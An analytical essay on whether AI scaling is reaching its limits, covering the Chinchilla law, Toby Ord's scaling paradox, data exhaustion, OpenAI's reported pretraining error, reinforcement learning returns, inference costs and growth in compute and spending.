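With either set of constants, the reducible loss falls in proportion to compute raised to a small negative power. For the published constants, the exponent is −αβ/(α + β), or −0.154, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss. Starting from Chinchilla, three successive tenfold increases would lower the loss by 0.07, then 0.05, then 0.04. The law predicts these shrinking gains. It would be failing only if the loss fell by less than the formula predicts for the compute and text used.

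### Ord's Scaling Paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Scaling Series*, finds it strange that such a law inspired a rush to build bigger models. He calls this the Scaling Paradox: AI improved remarkably fast as developers scaled it up, yet the scaling laws show "extremely poor returns to scale". *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues, had earlier found even poorer returns. Loss fell with roughly the 0.05 power of compute, so halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. According to Ord, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by roughly the same factor between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

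Ord thinks progress has been fast because spending grew fast enough to make up for the poor returns. Developers can't multiply their compute like that forever, and when they stop, growth in spending will no longer offset the poor returns. Ord concludes that extra compute will bring less progress than many people expect, which lengthens timelines.

The usual reply is that loss is a poor measure of what people get for their money. Most tokens are easy to predict because grammar, spelling or repetition determines them, and only a small share depend on knowledge or reasoning. Suppose that one token in every hundred of a mathematical proof takes insight. Raising a model's probability of getting those tokens right from 10% to 90% lowers its average loss by only 0.01 × ln 9, or about 0.022. If the proof needs five such insights, the chance of getting all five rises from 1 in 100,000 to 59%.

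The numbers are invented, but they show how a barely visible drop in loss could separate a model that is useless at mathematics from one that is good at it. A model could also lower its loss by the same 0.022 by guessing variable names and punctuation slightly better, without improving at mathematics. Nobody can calculate the gain in ability from the formula, so people have to train the model to find out.

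The reply gives a reason to doubt that returns in ability are as poor as returns in loss, but it doesn't address the other half of Ord's argument, which is about cost. If each step costs 50 or 90 times as much as the one before, even very valuable steps eventually become unaffordable.

### How much text is left

Pretraining needs growing amounts of data as well as compute. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024), a paper from Epoch AI, estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training runs kept growing as they had been, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, a period that has already begun. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 cites projections with the same dates for what it calls "peak data".

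The Chinchilla law can be used to estimate roughly how much training on 300 trillion tokens could reduce the loss. This table starts from the Chinchilla model and halves the reducible loss three times.

| Halvings | Compute, published constants | Text, published | Compute, corrected constants | Text, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 times | 17 trillion tokens | 49 times | 9 trillion tokens |
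| 2 | 8,300 times | 198 trillion | 2,400 times | 62 trillion |
| 3 | 760,000 times | 2,350 trillion | 116,000 times | 412 trillion |

With the published constants, the data stock is enough for two halvings but far short of a third. The corrected constants leave it just short of a third, and the amount needed is well within Epoch's interval. Revising one exponent from 0.28 to 0.366 therefore moves the data limit substantially.

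It also suggests that developers would run short of compute before they ran short of text. A GPT-5 that continued the growth of the earlier GPT models would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Under the corrected law, that much compute is best used on 50 to 60 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the stock. In practice, companies often use more text for the same compute. They train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because it is cheaper to run. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, some of them written by other models.

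Developers can stretch the supply by using the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes over a body of text were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that the benefit fades. Their formula for the equivalent amount of new text is

D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))],

where U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times, but no amount of repetition gets beyond 16.4 times. Epoch's 300 trillion already includes an allowance for repetition, so this isn't a further multiplier on top of it.

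Training on reworded text seems to work better than repeating the original. In its *Kimi K2* report (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared ten passes over the same text with one pass over each of ten rewordings by a model. Accuracy on factual questions was about 24% with repetition and 29% with rewording. The rewordings contained no new facts, so the model must have learned more of the old ones. Models can also add material that people never wrote down, by writing out solutions to problems whose answers a program can check. But careless use of model-written text can make later models worse.

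Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis that in 2024 Anthropic was already using its large Claude 3.5 Opus model, which it had finished but kept in-house, to produce training data for the smaller Sonnet. I know of no good estimate of how many effective tokens model-written text could add in total, to compare with Epoch's 300 trillion.

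### OpenAI's error figures

The best recent evidence on whether pretraining still works is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It reports the pretraining error of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which is information AI companies normally keep secret. The essay came out on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), and also proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity.

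The unit is log-perplexity per token, the same quantity as the loss in the Chinchilla law. If the figures use natural logarithms, as training software normally does, perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2.5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
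|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Unknown |

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. These figures can be far below Chinchilla's floor of 1.69 because code is more predictable than ordinary writing, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable.

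The error in this series barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except with GPT-4.5, a much larger model from February 2025 that scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The error fell sharply from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model has an even lower error. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation.

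Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of this curve may be an artefact of measurement. The set of held-out code is small, and OpenAI chose it. Training on more code will make a company's models better at predicting code, whether or not they improve at anything else. OpenAI's earlier models may even have written some of the held-out code, which could make it easy for newer ones to predict.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the comparison. OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary at GPT-4o, in 2024. If a file takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4's loss is 0.91 per token, its total loss on the file is 910. If the new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens for the same file, a model that predicts it equally well will have a loss of 910/950, or about 0.96 per token. An unchanged score of 0.91 would then hide a 5% improvement.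 If OpenAI didn't correct for this, models may have improved more during the flat stretch after GPT-4 than their scores suggest. The later drop is more reliable, provided that the tokenizer stayed the same from GPT-5.2 onwards.

The one outside check comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. He reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft used the same tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable. Because a second developer reached a similar level, the result is less likely to be purely a quirk of OpenAI's training data, although the two companies have worked together closely for years. Suleyman suggested that other laboratories might need to report bits per byte, which measures error against the length of the original file and so removes the effect of the tokenizer.

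How impressive the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is depends on the floor, which OpenAI says it doesn't know. The published Chinchilla exponent gives a rough estimate of the effective compute behind the fall for different guesses at the floor. The exponent comes from web text, not code, so only the pattern across those guesses matters, not the exact estimates.

| Assumed floor | Effective compute for 0.91 to 0.76 | Effective compute for 0.76 to 0.69 |
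|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 19 times | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 74 times | 42 times |

If the floor is low, OpenAI needs relatively little more compute to reach its next target. If the floor is 0.6, reaching the target takes 5.4 doublings of compute, nearly as many as the 6.2 for the whole fall from GPT-4, though the drop is less than half the size. Pachocki accepts that progress on the measure will seem to slow near the floor, but argues that smaller drops will then bring larger leaps in intelligence.

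Pachocki's account of how pretraining error relates to ability is the weakest part of the essay. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining error, yet the models of late 2025 could do far more than GPT-4. On METR's current suite, GPT-5 already had a time horizon about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. OpenAI concedes that step-by-step reasoning raises ability drastically without lowering perplexity. The model that began to solve open problems at 0.76 presumably also had better training of other kinds, so the lower error can't be the only cause. Pachocki also says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of error, so his expectation of another leap near 0.69 is hard to test.

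### The walls of 2024 and 2025

Reports spread in late 2024 that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Bloomberg and The Information wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with recent large training runs, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI's next big model, then called Orion, beat its predecessors, but by much less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. That December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the field's largest academic conference that the pretraining era was ending because the internet's data had run out. Dean Ball summarised the talk this way in the podcast episode *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*. Lambert, who trains models at the Allen Institute for AI, thought Sutskever was making the narrower claim that pretraining "as we know it" was ending.

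OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and its reception seemed to confirm that pretraining was reaching its limit. GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Ord wrote that the most important trend in modern AI had ended.

SemiAnalysis disagreed at the time. It said that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as expected, and that Anthropic held it back because a smaller model trained with its help was a better product. Anthropic's prices supported this explanation, since it charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. In October 2025 Transformer argued that pretraining had paused, not halted. A training run of 10^27 operations would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to resume the earlier trend of growing training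 compute.

OpenAI's figures suggest that progress from pretraining paused rather than reached its limit. GPT-4.5 had a markedly lower error than GPT-4, as expected from the extra compute, but customers didn't find it worth the price. Critics who said pretraining had reached its limit were right that it had stopped driving progress, and they noticed early. They were wrong if they expected that to last, or if they thought AI as a whole would stall. The figures don't show whether scale or better methods produced the gains of 2026, because OpenAI credits both without saying how much each contributed. If most of the gains came from better methods, then adding more compute and text to the old methods may still help as little as the critics said.

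Sutskever's point about data is also still partly right. A company can lower a model's error by choosing, repeating and rewriting text it already has, so falling error doesn't prove that text is plentiful. Ord allowed that the scaling laws might still hold, given enough compute and data, while companies lost the ability to exploit them. That describes 2024 better than "scaling is dead", though it too made the interruption sound final.

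The latest version of the claim that pretraining is reaching its limit comes from the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November 2026. Stanford University convenes a panel of experts for the study every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists 12 takeaways, the first of which is that the scaling paradigm "is running into data and compute constraints", which are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data, thinks that compute for frontier models costs too much, and expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to take over.

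The headline about running out of road is stronger than the takeaway, which describes constraints and a change of direction. The panel doesn't forecast a general slowdown. Its last takeaway is that the next five years should be as surprising as the past five if the current pace continues. The panel's account of scaling matches OpenAI's figures well for 2023 to 2025, but less well for 2026, because pretraining had begun to improve again months before the report came out. The panel had warned that readers would find the report out of date, and OpenAI published its figures 12 days after the report's release.

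## How far can reinforcement learning and longer reasoning carry progress?

The AI100 panel expects longer reasoning to replace larger pretraining runs as the main source of progress. Reinforcement learning (RL) made that reasoning possible at low cost because it began as a tiny part of the cost of training. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, each further gain costs far more. Longer reasoning also makes every answer more expensive, although the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

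### How RL produces longer reasoning

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes training a model to reason when it had never seen worked examples of reasoning. The model writes up to 128 answers to each problem, and a program or another AI model scores them. Training then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards.

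Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 32 of the 128 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 128 answers were correct, or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Microsoft therefore keeps only problems that the model solves between 10% and 80% of the time.

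If answers that check a step or try a second method succeed more often, training reinforces those habits, which take more tokens, even though nothing in the formula rewards length. Microsoft first capped answers at 8,000 tokens, then doubled the cap in stages to 128,000. Until the last stage, it also penalized length, more heavily on problems the model usually solved. An answer that reached the cap lost 0.2 points on a problem with an 80% success rate and 0.025 on one with a 10% success rate.

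Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that, under a similar penalty, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens. It then lengthened its reasoning again and scored even higher.

RL raises scores both by improving answers of a given length and by making longer reasoning useful. A developer pays for the first improvement once, during training, and for the second every time someone uses the model. Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the gain has come from longer reasoning. When he compared a base model with a reasoning model, he found a noticeable gain at a fixed length and a much larger one from using about 30 times as many tokens. RL added something like 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, but using 30 times as many tokens makes each answer cost 30 times as much.

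### How Ord reads the charts

Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, one as RL compute increases and the other as inference compute increases. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the axes are logarithmic and each seems to cover a hundredfold increase. A later chart from the launch of o3 extends the RL curve.

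| Chart | Kind of compute | Increase | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100 times |
| o1 | RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 4,300 times |
| o3 | RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 7,400 times |

The last two columns follow from Ord's readings. He rounds the RL slope to half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute therefore takes 10,000 times more RL compute. Ten times more RL compute gives the same gain as about three times more inference compute.

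Ord checks this conversion against later models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it. o3 also needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on tests of software engineering and graduate-level science, but this is weaker support because Ord assumes that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3.

Ord compares RL with pretraining using earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute matches a hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, a jump of that size would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. He finds this plausible because RL learns from so little information. Pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, while RL may give it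 a single score for thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Why the cheap gains run out

Even with such poor returns, RL was good value while it made up a small share of the training cost. If pretraining costs 1 unit, the total training cost changes as follows.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training cost | Rise in total cost from the last tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
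| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first two rows to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. OpenAI increased training cost by about 9% and got an improvement equivalent to tripling the length of every answer. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same improvement multiplies total training cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. By contrast, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. DeepSeek could therefore have increased its RL compute 27 times before the two were equal.

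In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord estimated in February 2026 that RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that, because OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford a run of that size. By his conversion, this hundredfold increase is worth about 33 points on a test like AIME, the same as reasoning for ten times as long. A GPT-sized jump takes six tenfold increases, so these two amount to about a third of one.

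After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total compute budget. If budgets triple every year, as Amodei says they do, a tenfold increase takes 2.1 years. OpenAI released o1, o3 and GPT-5 about four months apart, and on Ord's reading each used ten times as much RL compute as the one before.

Good results in 2026 don't refute this argument, because Ord expected only a slight slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027. He also noted that METR's time horizons could keep rising simply through higher spending on each task. But his premise that pretraining had stalled has since weakened, because OpenAI's error figures show that pretraining improved again in 2026.

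### Thin data and better methods

Epoch AI replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agreed that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but was wary of the 10,000-fold figure, which Ord had read from a few points on charts without numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL took up such a small share of the total. Better algorithms and more varied training tasks have probably made the curve steeper since then.

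Ord's result depends heavily on the slope of the RL curve. Doubling that slope would halve the number of tenfold increases needed, so the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold and RL would be as effective as inference. Epoch points to an experiment by Khatri and colleagues in which performance rose more than twice as steeply with a newer training recipe as with an older one, though the experiment used far less compute than OpenAI did.

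Amodei reports that scores rise log-linearly with RL across many kinds of task. Ord's charts are also log-linear, so this report does not by itself answer Ord, though some people take it that way. They disagree about how much each tenfold increase in RL raises scores and how many more increases are affordable. Amodei gave no slopes for his wider set of tasks. If those slopes are similar to the ones on AIME, his observation supports Ord's arithmetic and extends it beyond mathematics.

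### What the controlled experiments found

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to RL training:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R is the share of unseen problems the model solves after C units of RL compute. R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The team used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours correctly predicted the results up to 100,000 hours.

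Their best recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of about 61% and a steepness of about 2. With that steepness, a run achieves 50% of its possible gain at M, 80% at twice M, 94% at four times M and 99% at ten times M, so continuing beyond that adds very little.

But the ceiling applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and the researchers found several ways to raise it. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger model overtook the small one with a sixth of the RL compute. Larger batches of problems also helped, and more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 52% to 61%. Changes to how training averaged its errors or scaled its rewards mostly affected how quickly scores rose.

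It isn't always clear whether a change moves the ceiling or affects only efficiency. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) says that data, the quality of the checker, answer length and model design can move the ceiling, while numerical precision affects only efficiency. Khatri and colleagues' final tests partly support this. Once the rest of ScaleRL was in place, removing the precision fix hardly affected the small model's ceiling. The apparent limit on learning may have been a numerical fault that other changes could also repair.

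These curves are also much steeper than OpenAI's. With a steepness of 2, a run goes from 26% to 88% of its possible gain with less than five times more compute, whereas o1 and o3 together needed 10,000 times more to go from 26% to 88% on AIME. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI kept adding tasks and changing the model, while Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on one set of problems. Their slope is therefore a poor guide to returns at the largest companies. This weakens Epoch's use of the slope and any attempt to infer a general limit from the 61% ceiling.

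Most published runs stop before a ceiling would be visible. Meta reports log-linear gains on its training problems, and Microsoft reports them over thousands of training steps. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a trend predicts later scores. They fitted a log-linear curve and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the fits were often almost identical. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear curve, but the run on mathematics and code began to level off, and the log-linear curve increasingly overestimated its scores.

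The results of RL also depend on the pretraining before it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in chess, because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. The researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then applied RL on chess puzzles. The lower a model's pretraining error, the better it played after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. If this holds for the largest models, the recovery in pretraining in 2026 should also have made RL more productive. Ord's separate conversion rates do not include this effect.

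The chess results also suggest how to divide a training budget. The best share for RL rose with total compute, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Ord's rates lead to a similar figure. A GPT-sized jump takes two tenfold increases in pretraining compute, three in inference or six in RL, so the gains per tenfold increase are in the ratio 3:2:1. If each kind of compute has log-linear returns, the best split follows the same ratio, and Ord suggests this split as an example. RL would then get a quarter of the compute used for pretraining and RL combined.

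The match may be a coincidence, since chess models are tiny and Ord's rates are rough. But if the best share is near a quarter, developers could afford the second tenfold increase that Ord allows, but most of it would be wasted. A developer with that much money would do better to enlarge pretraining as well.

### Does the skill carry over to other tasks?

The case for reaching expert ability through RL is much stronger if training on checkable tasks also improves performance on other tasks. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training two models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other kinds of task one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every other kind of task.

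Amodei expects skills to spread once the training tasks are varied enough. Meta reports that Muse Spark improved smoothly on tasks it hadn't seen in training, but doesn't say how different they were from the training tasks. An experiment with one or two subjects can't refute Amodei's view, but this one does show that RL on mathematics doesn't reliably produce a general ability to reason. Developers may have to build tasks for one field after another, which is slower and more expensive than scaling up a single training method.

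Researchers also dispute whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use those it already has. One test is to let the model attempt a problem many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics tests, RL usually raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share solved within 1,024 attempts. The base model could solve more of the problems, but only very rarely. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the base model almost always failed, RL raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and its success rate within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

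RL reduced the average number of different methods Qwen used per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that was absent from the base model's 16 attempts. Some of those methods may not be new to the model, because a method that the base model uses once in 50 attempts would be missing from 16 attempts 72% of the time.

In chess, Shen and colleagues could directly examine the probability the model gave each move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% probability, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The trained models still struggled with lines longer than five moves.

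The distinction hardly matters for many uses. A model that solves a problem half the time is valuable, while one that solves it once in 1,000 attempts is useless unless someone can recognise the right answer. The distinction matters more for discoveries, where nobody knows the method in advance and the base model may assign that method almost no probability.

RL can also train models on tasks without a definite answer if a model acts as the judge. Microsoft trains for helpfulness partly in this way. The judge then limits what the model being trained can learn, as the *Primer*'s point about checkers implies. Ord thinks benchmark scores now represent models' other abilities less well than they did before reasoning models, because companies concentrate RL on tasks that are easy to verify and commercially important. METR's recent tests fit that view, since models could finish a week's programming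 but failed to design a useful AI evaluation.

### Is longer reasoning a lasting expense?

Prices per token and prices per task can move in opposite directions. In Epoch's example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The total cost fell about threefold, which implies that each token had become nearly three times as expensive. A threefold fall in eight months is a rate of about fivefold a year.

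Wider surveys give similar or faster rates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman (2026) that the cost of completing a task has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. Zhu's own index, which tracks list prices per token adjusted for the ability of the models on sale, fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). It didn't fall in the last six months of that period.

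Much of the difference comes from what the studies measure. Zhu tracks prices across the whole market, while the faster estimates mostly follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, so they reflect the prices paid by a buyer who always switches to the cheapest option. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. That result is weak evidence against the faster estimates, because it relied on token counts from mid-2026 for every earlier month and covered only 14 of the 87 models in Emberson and Roodman's data on the cheapest models.

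There are better reasons to suspect that the faster estimates are too high. Epoch warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be less reliable elsewhere. Zhu tested the effect of leaving out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models barely changed, but the measured fall in prices became much slower under two of three statistical methods. Even so, the cost of a given ability seems to fall quickly enough that no particular task stays expensive for long. Epoch gives the example of a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it. Two years later, the job costs $500 if the price falls tenfold each year, or $2,000 if it falls fivefold.

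The best available model remains expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. By Ord's conversion, a GPT-sized jump from inference alone takes a thousandfold increase in inference. If costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year, that increase would be possible in three to four years at the same price per answer, and sooner only if buyers paid more.

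Some customers will probably pay for longer reasoning, because it lets a model do longer jobs. If a job would take a person twice as long, automating it saves twice the wages, so a customer could pay twice as much for the computation. But the cost of an agent's work may be growing faster than the length of its tasks. Ord found signs of this in METR's data, though he calls the evidence weak and noisy. In a discussion with Ord, Ben West pointed out that if work is valued at a fixed hourly wage, such growth would eventually make longer jobs unprofitable. But he thought a fixed wage was too simple a measure of their value, because a finished product can be worth far more than the hours that went into it.

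Consumers can afford less. A $20 monthly subscription costs about 67 cents a day, and a thousand times that is $670 a day. Businesses with long, valuable tasks are the more likely buyers of much longer reasoning, at least until the price falls.

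## How long can compute, power and spending keep growing?

The scaling-limit claim could become true for economic reasons even while the scaling laws still hold, if a tenfold increase in compute brought its usual gain but nobody could pay for the next one. That had not happened by late 2026, when the world's AI computing capacity was still growing about 2.6-fold a year. But spending on it was close to 1% of world output, and at its recent growth rate would pass 5% around 2030. Unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, growth in compute will probably slow within about five years.

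### How fast each input is growing

The compute used to train the most notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI paper. For leading language models alone, Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. AI companies have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether the trend has continued.

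The data on hardware are better, because chip companies report their sales and satellites can photograph data centres. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip. Epoch earlier estimated that the world's total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The figures in its *AI chips*, from October and November 2026, are lower.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
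|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, leading language models | since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months |
| World AI computing capacity, earlier estimate | since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| World AI computing capacity, latest year | to late 2026 | 2.6 times | 9 months |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
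| Electrical power of the largest data centre | since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | recent years | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so growth was bound to slow. Epoch AI sees hints that it has kept slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia's sales for the quarter that ended in July did not yet include its new Rubin chips.

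Plans for the largest data centres also suggest slower growth. Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026. The next record in its table is a Google site with 2 million in October 2027, followed by a site in Cedar Rapids with 3.5 million that November and a Meta site with 3.7 million in January 2028. Doubling every seven months would require about 5 million by then. This evidence is weak, because developers can build a large data centre in less than two years, so some sites that will open in 2028 may not be in the table yet.

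Existing machines are large enough for training runs to have stayed on trend so far. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If Colossus 2 ran for three months at 40% of its peak speed, it would perform about 3.4 × 10^27 operations, seven times as many as Grok 4's training took. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach that level in September 2026. No company has said it has trained a model with that much compute.

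### More chips, better chips and longer runs

The compute in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed, how long the run lasts and how fully it uses the chips. The leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as powerful each year, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter summary of the Epoch paper. The number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year, so faster chips account for another factor of about 1.6. If training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the remaining factor of 1.6 must have come mostly from longer runs and better use of the chips. This split is rough because the paper's supercomputer data begin in 2019 and its training trend begins in 2010.

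Of the sources of growth in training compute, longer training runs will reach their limit first. If runs start at three months and get 1.6 times longer each year, they will last a full year after three years. By then, a developer would often do better to wait for faster chips and better methods than to start an even longer run. If runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from about fourfold a year to 2.5-fold.

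AI companies can also increase their compute faster than the world's total for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute. Epoch calculates that if two companies with a combined 20% share quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. If the world's total grew only 2.6-fold a year, they would reach that share in just over three years, in early 2029. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's total.

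### The spending ceiling

Epoch expected capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year. Suppose that AI spending is 1% of world output at the end of 2026 and that output grows 5% a year in money terms. AI spending would then reach a given share of output in these years:

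| Yearly growth in AI spending | 5% of output | 10% of output | 25% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2034 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 70% | 2030 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 150% | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |

Investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories, takes up about a quarter of world output. AI spending can't plausibly reach the level in the last column unless AI has already transformed the economy, and reaching the level in the middle column would be extraordinary.

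The 150% row shows what fourfold growth in compute would cost. In 2025, spending rose 70% and new compute was 2.7 times the previous year's, so each dollar bought about 60% more compute. At that rate of improvement, quadrupling new compute takes 2.5 times the spending, a 150% increase. Epoch estimates that chips usually improve by only about 30% a year, and at that rate spending would have to triple.

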